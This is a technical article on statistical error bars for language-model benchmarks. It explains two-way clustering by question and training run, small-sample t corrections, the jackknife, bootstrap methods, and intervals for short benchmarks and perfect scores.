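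Their analysis also lets us roughly guess how concentrated the patterns are. After standardizing the models' estimated abilities in each subject, the two leading components explained 37.6% and 17.0% of the variation between subjects. If the whole interaction had these proportions, $\rho_4$ would be at least 0.17, equivalent to six equal patterns or fewer. The normal approximation is unreliable with so few patterns in a degenerate grid without answer noise. But patterns within subjects, which the analysis omits, would lower $\rho_4$. The average over these models is also far from degenerate, because their general ability varies so much.

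Runs of a single recipe differ in fewer ways than models from different developers, so these studies provide little evidence about such models. The most detailed evidence comes from Jordan's 60,000 image classifiers. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independent errors by more than two percentage points. In one typical pair, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% the other. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. A single strong tendency that varied between runs would have produced many large departures, but this check could miss weak patterns spread over many images.

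Results differ for other training recipes. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. For the smaller model, real differences between runs had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, compared with a total standard deviation of 0.80. For the larger model, the figures were 2.08 and 2.24. The run part therefore dominates in the larger model's grid, but is small in the smaller model's, which depends on its remainder. Real differences between runs were also larger when the test images were unlike the training images. For ImageNet classifiers, the standard deviation of these differences was 0.034 points on the main validation set and 0.257 on a set of sketches.

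The seeds of an image classifier produced many weak patterns, but we can't assume that the seeds of a new recipe will do the same, because language models can also have strong habits, as in the Greek reasoning experiment.

### Checks to run on a grid

**Compare the estimated parts.** The mean squares introduced earlier give the remainder's estimated share of the variance of the average:

$$\frac{MS_E}{MS_Q + MS_R - MS_E}.$$

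A share of a few percent is reassuring. In the invented grid of four questions and three runs, the share is 21%. This check can mistake interaction for a question part. In the true-or-false test, runs that happen to answer "true" more often make all the true statements look easier. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level would find differences in difficulty in about 30% of large grids of this kind, although every statement has the same expected score. With few runs, the estimate of the run part is also very imprecise.

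A two-way variance estimate that is negative, or positive but below $MS_E/NM$, suggests that the grid may be close to degenerate, because the true variance can't be lower than the remainder's contribution, $\sigma^2_E/NM$. A low estimate doesn't prove that a few patterns dominate. With five runs, thousands of questions and only answer noise, the estimate is less than a quarter of the true variance 9% of the time. A positive estimate doesn't rule out the problem either, since even the pure product gives a positive estimate in 61% of large grids.

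**Inspect the leading patterns of the remainder.** Subtract each question's average and each run's average from the scores, and add back the overall average:

$$r_{ij} = Y_{ij} - \bar{Y}_{i\cdot} - \bar{Y}_{\cdot j} + \bar{Y}.$$

A singular value decomposition, available in any numerical software, splits this table into patterns ordered by strength. Each pattern's share is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values, and the sum of the squared shares estimates $\rho_4$. For the small invented grid, the shares are 60% and 40%, so the estimate is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$.

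$M$ runs can have at most $M-1$ patterns, so the estimated ratio is never below $1/(M-1)$. With five runs the minimum is 0.25, even if the scores are pure noise. The leading share is therefore more useful. If no pattern dominates and there are many questions, it should be only a little above 25%. Shuffling each question's remainders among the runs, recentering the table and repeating the decomposition shows how large the leading share can get by chance.

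With only five runs, the decomposition can't distinguish five patterns from fifty. Answer noise also makes real patterns harder to see, though averaging repeated answers helps. If only one run in ten shows a certain behavior, there is a 59% chance that none of the five runs shows it.

For multiple-choice tests, it also helps to count how often each run chooses each answer. These counts clearly show a habit of answering "true" or "unknown", even when the runs have nearly identical accuracy. They don't show whether a run is better at some topics than others, such as algebra than geometry, so a table of each run's accuracy by topic is also useful.

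## Too few runs, models or questions

Averages rarely stay non-normal in large grids. A much more common reason for two-way intervals to fail is that the study has only a handful of training runs, which give a poor estimate of how much runs vary.

If a claim's error comes almost entirely from differences between runs, and the run parts are normally distributed, the average is normal even with two runs. But the standard error has to be estimated from the same few scores. With the factor $M/(M-1)$, the variance estimate is right on average, but it is skewed, so it is too low in 59% of studies with five runs and 68% of studies with two. The standard error is less than half its true size in 9% of studies with five runs, 22% with three and 38% with two. Studies with standard errors this small report short intervals that often miss the true value.

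The remedy dates from 1908, when William Gosset showed that the error of an average, divided by its estimated standard error, follows a t distribution. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal, and its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information behind the variance estimate. With $M$ runs, there are $M-1$ degrees of freedom. For 95% coverage, the confidence interval has to use the t distribution's critical value instead of 1.96.

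| Runs | Coverage of ±1.96 SE | Coverage without $M/(M-1)$ | Correct multiplier | Average 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 60.2% | 12.706 | ±14.3 |
| 3 | 81.1% | 74.9% | 4.303 | ±4.4 |
| 5 | 87.8% | 84.6% | 2.776 | ±2.3 |
| 10 | 91.8% | 90.4% | 2.262 | ±1.4 |

The last column uses the correct multiplier and assumes that runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. A third run shortens the average interval by more than two thirds, the largest reduction per added run in the table.

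The three runs in the Greek reasoning experiment averaged 73.8. An interval of ±1.96 standard errors is 68.8 to 78.7, but using the multiplier for three runs widens it to 62.9 to 84.7.

Even the larger multiplier depends on the run parts being roughly normal, and it can't make up for a kind of run that never appeared. Suppose a recipe usually scores about 76, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, but one run in five fails and scores about 68. The true mean is 74.4. About a third of five-run studies will contain no failed runs, and these will report an interval of roughly 76 ± 0.4, which excludes the true mean. Across all five-run studies, the interval contains the true mean about 67% of the time.

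### When five runs are enough

Most claims have error from both questions and runs, so $M-1$ is only the worst case. In a complete grid, an approximation that Franklin Satterthwaite published in the 1940s gives the effective degrees of freedom of the mean-square variance estimate:

$$\nu = \frac{(MS_Q + MS_R - MS_E)^2}{\dfrac{MS_Q^2}{N-1} + \dfrac{MS_R^2}{M-1} + \dfrac{MS_E^2}{(N-1)(M-1)}}.$$

The numerator is the square of the variance estimate, up to a constant factor. The denominator measures how uncertain that estimate is. Each mean square contributes a term proportional to its square divided by its degrees of freedom. The next table applies the formula to the two running examples with 500 questions and five runs, using the expected mean squares.

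| | Mean of one recipe | Gap between two recipes |
|---|---|---|
| $MS_Q$ | 0.8796 | 0.26 |
| $MS_R$ | 0.2796 | 0.56 |
| $MS_E$ | 0.0796 | 0.16 |
| Effective degrees of freedom | 55 | 5.5 |
| Correct multiplier | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Standard error (points) | 2.08 | 1.62 |
| 95% interval (points) | ±4.2 | ±4.1 |
| Coverage of ±1.96 SE | 94.5% | 90% |

Five runs are therefore enough to put an error bar on one recipe's mean, but they are a weak basis for comparing two recipes. Only the run mean square is poorly estimated, and it makes up 26% of the sum $MS_Q + MS_R - MS_E$ for the single mean and 85% for the comparison. Dividing $M-1$ by the square of this share gives nearly the same degrees of freedom, about 60 and 5.6. For the earlier gap of 2.5 points, the p-value rises from 0.12 with the normal distribution to 0.18 with the t distribution.

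Five runs can be too few for a longer benchmark. With 5,000 questions, the standard error of one recipe's mean falls from 2.08 to 1.07 points, but most of the remaining variance comes from the runs. The effective degrees of freedom therefore fall from 55 to fewer than 8, which raises the t multiplier for a 95% interval to about 2.3.

The mean squares in the formula are estimates. If the five runs happen to have similar scores, the standard error comes out too small and the degrees of freedom too large, and both errors make the interval too narrow. In the paired comparison, $MS_R$ is less than a quarter of its expected value in 9% of studies. At exactly a quarter, the formula gives 11 degrees of freedom and an interval of ±2.1 points, when ±4.1 would be right.

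An analyst can easily gain degrees of freedom in two ways. The first applies when the runs of two recipes share no seeds. Keeping all ten runs separate, instead of subtracting them in pairs, then gives eight degrees of freedom for the run variance instead of four. In the example, this doubles the effective degrees of freedom to about 11 and shortens the interval to ±3.6 points. The second is to pool the variance across recipes that vary by similar amounts. Three runs of each of five recipes give ten degrees of freedom, which lowers the multiplier for a claim dominated by run effects from 4.303 to 2.228.

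Regressions have no equally convenient formula. As of March 2026, MacKinnon and colleagues knew of no method for calculating degrees of freedom with two-way clustering, although methods exist for one-way clustering. Researchers conventionally use the number of clusters in the smaller dimension minus one, $\min(N, M) - 1$. For the mean of one recipe in the example, this would give a multiplier of 2.776 and an interval of ±5.8 points, much wider than necessary. For the gap, it would give ±4.5 points, only slightly too wide.

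### What simulations with few clusters show

The convention can also leave intervals too narrow. Cameron and colleagues simulated grids with one observation per cell. Each error was the sum of a row part, a column part and a remainder, all with equal variance. They tested two explanatory variables, one correlated within rows and the other within columns. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis.

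| Grid | Row variable, ±1.96 | Column variable, ±1.96 | Row variable, t | Column variable, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 12.6% | 13.4% |
| 10 × 100 | 14.2% | 8.1% | 9.2% | 4.6% |
| 20 × 20 | 10.3% | 9.6% | 8.7% | 7.6% |
| 50 × 50 | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| 100 × 100 | 6.4% | 5.3% | 6.1% | 5.1% |

With ten clusters and an unbiased variance estimate, a multiplier of 1.96 should give only 8.2% false positives. The actual rate in the smallest grid is twice that, largely because the two-way variance is biased downward in small grids, and a larger multiplier corrects only part of the problem. The 10-by-100 grid shows the same pattern as the two running examples. Its ten rows are too few for the variable that depends on rows, but the t-test for the other variable works well on the same data.

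MacKinnon and colleagues simulated a wider range of conditions in their paper on the wild bootstrap. Each simulated dataset had 6,400 observations, with normal errors and a skewed explanatory variable, and they varied the strength of the dependence over 70 settings. The next table gives the average distance, in percentage points, between the actual false positive rate and 5%.

| Clusters | Two-way SE, t | Without the subtraction, t | Two-way SE, wild bootstrap |
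|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 9.22 | 1.83 | 0.54 |
| 10 × 40 | 4.64 | 1.29 | 0.30 |
| 20 × 20 | 5.67 | 1.29 | 0.28 |
| 40 × 40 | 3.62 | 1.28 | 0.21 |
| 80 × 80 | 2.36 | 2.04 | 0.14 |

The usual t-test consistently rejected the null hypothesis too often, so an error of 9.22 percentage points means a false positive rate of about 14% instead of 5%. MacKinnon and colleagues call this worrying because the test was by far the most common procedure in applied work.

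Leaving out the subtraction works partly by luck, because double counting makes the variance too large and so offsets the downward bias from having few clusters. When the errors were independent, this version rejected only 0.7% to 1.7% of true hypotheses. With 80 clusters in each dimension, the downward bias had largely gone, and this version's average error was slightly larger than with ten.

The smallest dimension in any of these simulations had ten clusters, and the smallest in the jackknife simulations described below had eight. Neither set provides direct evidence about grids with three or five runs, where we should expect worse performance.

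### Many models, but few of one kind

A regression can have too few clusters even when it covers dozens of models. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, note that tests can reject far too often, even with many clusters, when a few clusters are much larger than the rest or when only a few clusters received the treatment.

The second situation is common in studies of language models. Suppose a researcher compares three open models with 37 closed ones. Nearly all the uncertainty in the estimated gap between the two groups' averages comes from the average of the three open models. If models vary equally within each group but the analysis doesn't assume this, Satterthwaite's approximation gives about 2.3 degrees of freedom. The multiplier should therefore be nearly 4, but software that counts 40 clusters uses 2.02.

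MacKinnon and colleagues measure this imbalance with partial leverage, a cluster's share of the variation that remains in the explanatory variable after accounting for the other variables. Each open model has a share of 31%, about 12 times the average. A simpler check is to drop each model in turn and see how much the estimate changes.

Clustering by developer or model family can also leave too few clusters. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that the usual advice to cluster at the highest level is dangerous in that case, because the standard errors tend to be too small. Another common rule, using whichever level gives the largest standard error, is less likely to produce false positives, but the intervals may be wider than necessary. A study with 42 models from six families could compute standard errors clustered by model and by family, and use the larger.

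### The two-way cluster jackknife

A jackknife measures how much an estimate changes when part of the data is left out. The version for two-way clustering works as follows:

1. Leave out one question at a time, with all its scores, and recompute the estimate.
2. For each omission, square the difference from the full estimate. Add up the squares and multiply by $(N-1)/N$.
3. Do the same with runs, using $(M-1)/M$, and with single cells, using $(NM-1)/NM$.
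4. Add the results for questions and runs, and subtract the result for cells.

In the invented grid of four questions and three runs, leaving out each run in turn gives averages of 0.375, 0.5 and 0.625. Their squared differences from 0.5 add up to 0.03125, and two thirds of that is a variance of 0.0208. Leaving out each question in turn gives a variance of 0.0463, and leaving out each cell in turn gives 0.0227. Adding the run and question variances and subtracting the cell variance gives 0.0444, so the standard error is 0.211.

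For the plain average of a complete grid, the jackknife gives the same result as the usual formula with separate small-sample factors, so it has the same downward bias. It can be much better for regressions and unequal clusters.

A one-way example shows why. Suppose a test has eight questions about one passage and one question about each of two others. A model gets six of the eight right and misses the other two, for a score of 60%. Clustering by passage, with the factor 3/2, gives a standard error of 18 points. The long passage dominates the average, so its own deviation from that average looks small. Leaving it out reveals how much depends on it, since the score drops to zero, and the jackknife standard error is 50 points. (Three passages are too few for either number to be reliable.)

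MacKinnon and colleagues simulated regressions with 15 clusters in one dimension and 12 in the other. As they made the cluster sizes more unequal, the false positive rate of the conventional two-way test rose sharply. The jackknife test's rate stayed close to 5% and was 6.1% in the most extreme case.

They also tried real data on 28,599 young immigrant men in Canada, covering 12 years and ten provinces that contributed between 163 and 6,554 observations each. They repeatedly added an artificial minimum wage that could not have affected earnings. The conventional two-way test gave a significant result 24% of the time, and the jackknife test did so 6.5% of the time. For the actual minimum wage, the p-value was 0.014 with the conventional test and 0.081 with the jackknife.

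These tests still used the t distribution with $\min(N, M) - 1$ degrees of freedom. The proof that the jackknife works in large samples does not cover the non-normal averages described earlier. The jackknife also fails if a coefficient depends on a single cluster. For example, if only one model in a study is open, the effect of openness cannot be estimated when that model is left out.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

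The wild cluster bootstrap replaces the t table with a distribution that it builds from the data. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend applying it to the dimension with fewer clusters. To test whether the gap between two recipes is zero, using a grid of differences:

1. Divide the average difference by its two-way standard error to get the t-statistic.
2. Take the residuals that would apply if the hypothesis were true. For a gap of zero, these are the differences themselves.
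3. Flip a coin for each pair of runs. On heads, leave the whole column as it is, and on tails, reverse the sign of every difference in it.
4. Compute the t-statistic for the new grid, including a new two-way standard error.
5. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of repeats with a t-statistic at least as far from zero as the original.

The 95% interval contains every hypothetical gap that this test doesn't reject at the 5% level when the gap is first subtracted from the differences. The method works well because the two-way formula has similar errors in the artificial grids and the real one. If the standard error tends to be too small, the artificial t-statistics are also too large, which raises the threshold for significance.

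With few runs, however, there are very few sign patterns, because $M$ columns allow only $2^M$. Reversing every sign in a pattern changes only the sign of the t-statistic, so a two-sided test has at most $2^{M-1}$ distinct values.

| Runs | Sign patterns | Distinct values | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 0.031 |
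| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 0.002 |

With five runs, the test can never reach the 5% level, however large the gap. Repeating it 9,999 times doesn't help, because there are only 32 patterns to draw. Some software counts only repeats that are strictly more extreme than the original, so it can report a p-value of zero. With five runs, that zero means only that the real data ranked first out of 16.

MacKinnon and colleagues warn of problems with multiplying each cluster by 1 or −1 at random when there are fewer than about ten clusters. Webb, one of those colleagues, has proposed choosing from six possible values instead. Five runs then allow 7,776 patterns and much finer p-values, but the data still contain only five draws of the run effect.

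The bootstrap can reverse the conclusion of the usual two-way test. MacKinnon and colleagues reanalyzed a study of 20,027 people from 185 ethnic groups, which tested whether people trust their neighbors less if their ethnic group suffered more from the slave trade. With clustering by ethnic group and by 1,257 districts, the bootstrap p-value was 0.002. But people in the same country may also resemble one another, and there were only 16 countries. With clustering by ethnic group and country, the usual two-way test gave a p-value of 0.005, while the bootstrap gave 0.14.

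Flipping signs along one dimension preserves the dependence within that dimension but not within the other. MacKinnon and colleagues note that the smaller dimension may be the wrong choice if dependence is much stronger within the larger one. The mean of one recipe in the 500-by-5 example is such a case, because most of its variance comes from questions. Flipping signs by question also avoids the shortage of sign patterns.

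In their later work on the jackknife, the same researchers call the bootstrap "not entirely satisfactory" for two-way clustering because it loses some of the dependence in the data, and for now they recommend the jackknife with the t distribution. For one-way clustering, they advise against trusting either the bootstrap or the conventional test without further investigation if the two clearly disagree, which is sensible for two-way clustering too.

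### Short benchmarks and perfect scores

A benchmark can also have too few questions. Benchmarks that require expert work often have fewer than 100, and many larger ones report separate scores for small categories. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem are unsuitable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

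Their main simulation drew a model's true accuracy at random between 0% and 100%, then generated right and wrong answers to 3, 10, 30 or 100 independent questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Ordinary bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the questions, also contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time.

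The problem is most obvious when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If every answer is right, the estimated variance is zero and the interval has no width. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets a perfect score on a 100-question test 13% of the time, and the usual interval has only 87% coverage. The two-way formula has the same flaw, since all three of its variances are zero when every answer in every run is correct.

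Better intervals are readily available for independent right-or-wrong answers. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy $p$ for which

$$|\bar{s} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}.$$

It calculates the variance at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed score, so a perfect score no longer gives an interval of zero width. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and always has at least 95% coverage, but it is often wider than necessary. A simple Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. After $S$ right answers out of $N$, the accuracy has a Beta$(1+S,\ 1+N-S)$ distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. The table compares these methods on a test of 20 questions.

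| Method | 20 right | 19 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 85% to 105% |
| Wilson | 84% to 100% | 76% to 99% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83% to 100% | 75% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 84% to 100% | 76% to 99% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. Their simulation gives the Bayesian interval an advantage because it draws all accuracies with equal probability, as that interval assumes, so the interval's coverage must be right on average. With other distributions, such as mostly strong or mostly weak models, Bayesian coverage was generally no worse than that of the usual interval. The Wilson interval also did well without this advantage, so the case against the normal approximation doesn't depend on accepting Bayesian methods.

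For questions grouped by passage, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave intervals with correct coverage in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues use a statistical model in which each passage has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall accuracy. They draw many possible values of the overall accuracy and of the spread between passages, weight each combination by how well it explains the data, and compute the interval from the weighted values. This was the only method they tested that had correct coverage at every sample size, but the data were again simulated from the model it assumes. They use a similar method to compare two AI models on the same questions.

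Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual interval is fine when its assumptions hold, but they don't set a number of questions above which it becomes safe. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples. Miller recommends the usual interval using examples with thousands of questions, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

All these experiments treat the models as fixed. A Bayesian model could include differences between training runs too, but it would need a prior distribution for their standard deviation. With three runs, that prior would largely determine the width of the interval.

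### A single run

One training run gives no estimate of the variance between runs. The correction $M/(M-1)$ divides by zero, there are no degrees of freedom, and the jackknife has no data left after omitting the only run. Without that correction, the two-way formula misleadingly gives a variance of exactly zero, whatever the scores are, because the run's deviations add up to zero and the question and cell terms are identical, so they cancel. More questions, repeated answers or further checkpoints from the same run don't help, so the error bar can cover only this trained model.

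A team that can't afford a second run can still report how much variation between runs its conclusion would survive. Suppose recipe B beats recipe A by 5 points on 500 questions, with one run of each, and the paired test gives a standard error of 1.9 points. The gap is significant if only the questions and answers vary. It stops being significant at the 5% level if runs of each recipe have a standard deviation of more than 1.2 points:

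$$1.96\sqrt{1.9^2 + 2 \times 1.2^2} \approx 5.$$

Readers can compare 1.2 with the published standard deviations for similar training recipes. Borrowing a standard deviation from another recipe makes it possible to calculate a full error bar, but that part of it is then an assumption about the new recipe rather than a measurement.

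## Intervals for grids where the usual formula is unsafe

In a degenerate grid with one dominant pattern, the two-way formula often subtracts more than it added, which leaves a negative variance. The simplest repair is to leave out the subtraction and use

$$\hat{V}_{\text{question}} + \hat{V}_{\text{run}}.$$

This can't be negative. In a large grid of the true-or-false kind, its ratio to the true variance tends to $Z_1^2 + Z_2^2$, without the −1 that caused the trouble. The error of the average, divided by the new standard error, then tends to

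$$\frac{Z_1Z_2}{\sqrt{Z_1^2+Z_2^2}},$$

which happens to be exactly normal with a standard deviation of ½. An interval of ±1.96 standard errors therefore reaches 3.92 standard deviations in each direction, and coverage rises from about 60% to 99.99%.

The drawback of this formula is that it counts the remainder twice. If the remainder supplies a share $s$ of the variance of the average, the standard error is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{1+s}$. In the 500-by-5 example, the standard error is 4% too large for the mean of one recipe, where $s$ is 7%, and 11% too large for the gap between two recipes, where $s$ is 24%. When all the scores are independent, the remainder supplies all of the variance, so the interval is about 1.4 times as long as it should be.

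Leaving out the subtraction raises the typical standard error for the gap between two recipes from 1.62 to 1.81 points. But the larger variance estimate is also more stable, with about 8.6 effective degrees of freedom instead of 5.5, so the t multiplier falls from 2.50 to 2.28. The interval is ±4.1 points either way. Leaving out the subtraction is most useful when the five pairs of runs happen to give similar results. If the run mean square is only a quarter of its expected value, both intervals are too short, but the usual one shrinks to ±2.1 points and the one without the subtraction to ±2.6.

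### Two other quick repairs

Setting negative variances to zero, as some software does, doesn't restore coverage. A better rule is to use the largest of the variance clustered by question, the variance clustered by run and the two-way variance. The table compares the three repairs in a very large grid. Length is the average interval length relative to ±1.96 true standard errors.

| Repair | Independent scores: coverage | Length | Product: coverage | Length |
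|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set negative values to zero | 95% | 1.0 | 60% | 0.8 |
| Leave out the subtraction | 99.4% | 1.4 | 99.99% | 1.3 |
| Use the largest variance | 95% | 1.0 | 99.98% | 1.1 |

In the earlier example with 510 true statements and 53 runs that always answer "true", the first rule gives 50.06% with no uncertainty. Leaving out the subtraction gives 50.06 ± 0.27, and using the largest variance gives 50.06 ± 0.20. Both intervals contain the true value of 50%.

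Using the largest variance is clearly the better choice in a big grid, since it doesn't widen the interval when the usual formula works. It helps less with few runs. In the five-run comparison of two recipes, the run mean square falls below the remainder mean square in about 11% of studies. The largest of the three variances is then the one clustered by question, which omits the run component. For a grid with so few runs, skipping the subtraction seems safer.

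Menzel cites an argument by Peter McCullagh that no nonnegative quadratic function of the scores can estimate the variance consistently in every case. This limit also applies to an ordinary bootstrap, including the Multi-Bootstrap, because its variance estimate is a function of this kind.

### Menzel's bootstrap

Menzel gets around McCullagh's argument by splitting the scores into parts first and treating each part differently. The procedure for an average is:

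1. Compute each question's average and each run's average, and subtract the overall average from both. These are estimates of the question and run parts. What is left of each score is its estimated remainder.
2. Estimate the variances $\sigma^2_Q$ and $\sigma^2_R$. If either is above a threshold, keep both sets of parts but shrink them slightly, because each row or column average also contains some of the remainder. If both are below their thresholds, drop the parts.
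3. Draw $N$ questions and $M$ runs at random, with replacement.
4. For each cell of the new grid, add up the overall average, the two parts (if kept) and the remainder belonging to that question and run. Before adding the remainder, multiply it by two random weights, one for the question and one for the run. Each weight has mean 0 and variance 1.
5. Average the new grid. Repeat about 1,000 times, and use the spread of these averages around the original one to form the interval.

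The weights in step 4 reproduce the non-normal shape. All cells in a row share a row weight and all cells in a column share a column weight, so a dominant pattern becomes a product of two random averages, as it does in the real grid. If the remainder is only answer noise, the same weights give a normal distribution.

The weak point is the choice in step 2. The suggested thresholds are $\log M/M$ for the question part and $\log N/N$ for the run part. They shrink slowly enough that, for any fixed recipe, the bootstrap eventually makes the right choice as the grid grows. But in the small-shift example, the question or run part has a variance of $1/N$ in an $N$-by-$N$ grid. This is below the threshold, so the bootstrap usually drops the part even though it supplies half the variance of the average. In simulations by Hounyo and colleagues, coverage was 93.3% with 25 rows and columns, 92.8% with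 50 and 92.2% with 100. In an extremely large grid it would fall to about 89%.

The choice can be much worse in a benchmark grid. With five runs, the threshold for the question part is 0.32. Right-or-wrong scores have a variance of at most 0.25, so the question part almost never passes its test. In the 500-by-5 example, the run part fails its test too, so the bootstrap would drop 93% of the variance of the average and give a standard error of 0.56 points instead of 2.08. If we wrote the same scores as 0 and 100, the bootstrap would usually keep both parts, because the variances would be 10,000 times larger and the thresholds would not change.

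Dividing the scores by the standard deviation of the remainder removes this dependence on units. That is enough for the mean of one recipe, but not for the gap between two recipes, where both parts would still fail in about nine studies out of ten and the standard error would be 0.80 points instead of 1.62. The theory behind the method assumes that both dimensions grow at the same rate, and a grid with five columns is far from meeting that assumption.

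Menzel also describes a cautious version that keeps the question and run parts, with a deliberately large weight, when their estimated variances are below the thresholds, instead of dropping them. Its intervals are valid in every case for large grids, but they can be too long.

### Averaging cells that share nothing

Hounyo and colleagues took a different approach in November 2026, which uses only selected cells.

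When there are fewer runs than questions, we can assign each run a different question at random and keep only those $M$ scores. Hounyo and colleagues call this selection a matching. In the invented grid of four questions and three runs, we might keep run 1's answer to question 2, run 2's answer to question 4 and run 3's answer to question 1, which score 1, 0 and 1. No two of these scores share a question or a run, so they are independent, and the ordinary central limit theorem applies to their average.

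One matching wastes nearly all the data, so they draw $B$ matchings independently and average the results. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single score and $V$ the variance of the full-grid average, the variance of the new estimate is

$$V + \frac{1}{B}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{M} - V\right).$$

The first term is the error that the full grid would have anyway. The second comes from the random choice of cells and shrinks as $B$ grows. To estimate the whole expression, let $s^2_Q$ be the variance of the question averages, $s^2_R$ the variance of the run averages, $s^2_E$ the average squared remainder and $s^2$ the variance of all the scores. Then

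$$\hat{V}_B = \left(1-\frac{1}{B}\right)\left(\frac{s^2_Q}{N} + \frac{s^2_R}{M} + \frac{s^2_E}{NM}\right) + \frac{s^2}{MB}.$$

Nothing is subtracted, so the estimate can't be negative. The interval is the matching average ±1.96 times the square root of $\hat{V}_B$.

The number of matchings has to be small relative to the number of runs. The method works in a degenerate grid because the error from choosing cells at random is approximately normal and much larger than the non-normal error. In the pure product with 100 rows and 100 columns, the non-normal error makes up 4% of the variance with 4 matchings, 18% with 21 and half with 100. With far more matchings than that, the estimate approaches the full-grid average, and the non-normal error dominates again.

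Hounyo and colleagues recommend setting the number of matchings to the cube root of the smaller dimension, $M$, rounded down. They suggest $M/\log M$ when short intervals matter more. The table shows their results for 100-by-100 grids with 1, 4 or 21 matchings. Each entry gives coverage followed by average length, from 10,000 simulated grids.

| Design | 1 matching | 4 matchings | 21 matchings | Menzel's bootstrap |
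|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | 95.0%, 0.390 | 95.7%, 0.205 | 97.8%, 0.108 | 94.6%, 0.039 |
| Additive effects | 95.2%, 0.553 | 95.0%, 0.551 | 95.0%, 0.551 | 95.0%, 0.553 |
| Product | 95.2%, 0.388 | 95.9%, 0.203 | 97.9%, 0.107 | 95.9%, 0.045 |
| Product with a small shift | 95.1%, 0.390 | 95.7%, 0.207 | 97.9%, 0.113 | 92.2%, 0.050 |

The matching interval has at least 95% coverage in every design, to within simulation error. With additive effects, using it adds no length, because each matching in a square grid uses every row and every column once. In the other three designs, the recommended version is four to five times as long as the bootstrap interval. Using 21 matchings halves the length but makes coverage too high, mainly because the part of $\hat{V}_B$ for the full grid includes the remainder about three times.

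The cube-root rule is also safer for recipes whose runs occasionally fail. Every matching includes every run, so one failed run lowers all of them, and drawing more matchings doesn't average out the effect. Hounyo and colleagues show that, under weak limits on extreme scores, the number of matchings must grow more slowly than the square root of $M$.

### Why this is possible despite the impossibility result

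Menzel's proof relies on pairs of recipes that we can't tell apart using the data, even though their full-grid averages have different distributions. With the matching estimator, we don't need to tell them apart.

For the earlier recipes A and B, with 100 runs and 1,000 statements, the full-grid averages had standard errors of 0.16 and 0.22 points. With four matchings, the standard errors become 2.50 and 2.51 points, because nearly all of the error comes from the variance of single scores, which is 0.25 under both recipes. Both distributions are also close to normal, so an analyst who can't tell which recipe produced the data can report the same interval for either.

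In the example, the valid interval is more than ten times as long as the one we would use if we knew which recipe we had.

The method is even worse for typical benchmark grids. With five runs, the cube root is 1.7, so the default is one matching, which uses five of the 2,500 scores in the 500-by-5 example. The standard error would be 22 points, compared with 2.08 for the full grid. The alternative rule gives three matchings, or 15 scores, and a standard error of 13 points. Each matching covers only five of the 500 questions, whereas a matching in a square grid would cover them all, so differences in difficulty also add to the error. There is also no reason to trust a normal approximation for the average of five right-or-wrong scores.

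A second matching requires eight runs and a fourth requires 64. The method could be practical for a leaderboard with thousands of models, but such grids are rarely close to degenerate. Comparisons of nearly equal recipes are more likely to be close to degenerate, but they seldom have more than a few runs.

A further, practical drawback is that the estimate depends on a random draw, so two analysts with the same scores can report different averages. A team using this method would have to fix the number of matchings and the random seed before looking at the results. Otherwise, it could keep redrawing until it liked the answer.

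### Newer methods that use the whole grid

The wild bootstrap of Hounyo and Lin keeps the full-grid average and improves on Menzel's choice between cases. Like Menzel's method, it splits the scores into question parts, run parts and remainders. It then draws a random sign for each question and each run, multiplies each question or run part by its own sign, and multiplies each remainder by the signs of both its question and its run. The shared signs preserve any connection between parts, such as between a run's overall quality and the pattern of its errors.

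The method first builds a bootstrap distribution that keeps the question and run parts unless they look negligible. It uses this distribution if it passes a test of normality, and otherwise switches to stricter thresholds like Menzel's. The order matters because the strict thresholds do harm mainly in borderline grids with a normal average, where they drop question or run parts that should stay. In Hounyo and Lin's simulations of that case, the version with only strict thresholds rejected true hypotheses far too often even in large samples, while the combined version performed well.

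The combined method works uniformly in four of the five cases in the classification. In the fifth, where the question and run parts are comparable to a non-normal remainder, none of the simulated methods kept improving as the grid grew. The theory also requires many questions and many runs. The random signs can persist from one column to the next, which could be useful when the columns are successive checkpoints of one training run, because it allows for dependence between neighboring checkpoints that the ordinary two-way formula ignores.

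*Analytic inference with two-way clustering* (Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch, 2025) gives a repair that needs no bootstrap. It prevents negative variances and agrees with the usual test in large samples when the average is normal. For non-normal averages, it gives up exact coverage and is conservative, possibly even in the fifth case. This is sensible for most users, because an interval that is too long in a rare case does less harm than one that is too short.

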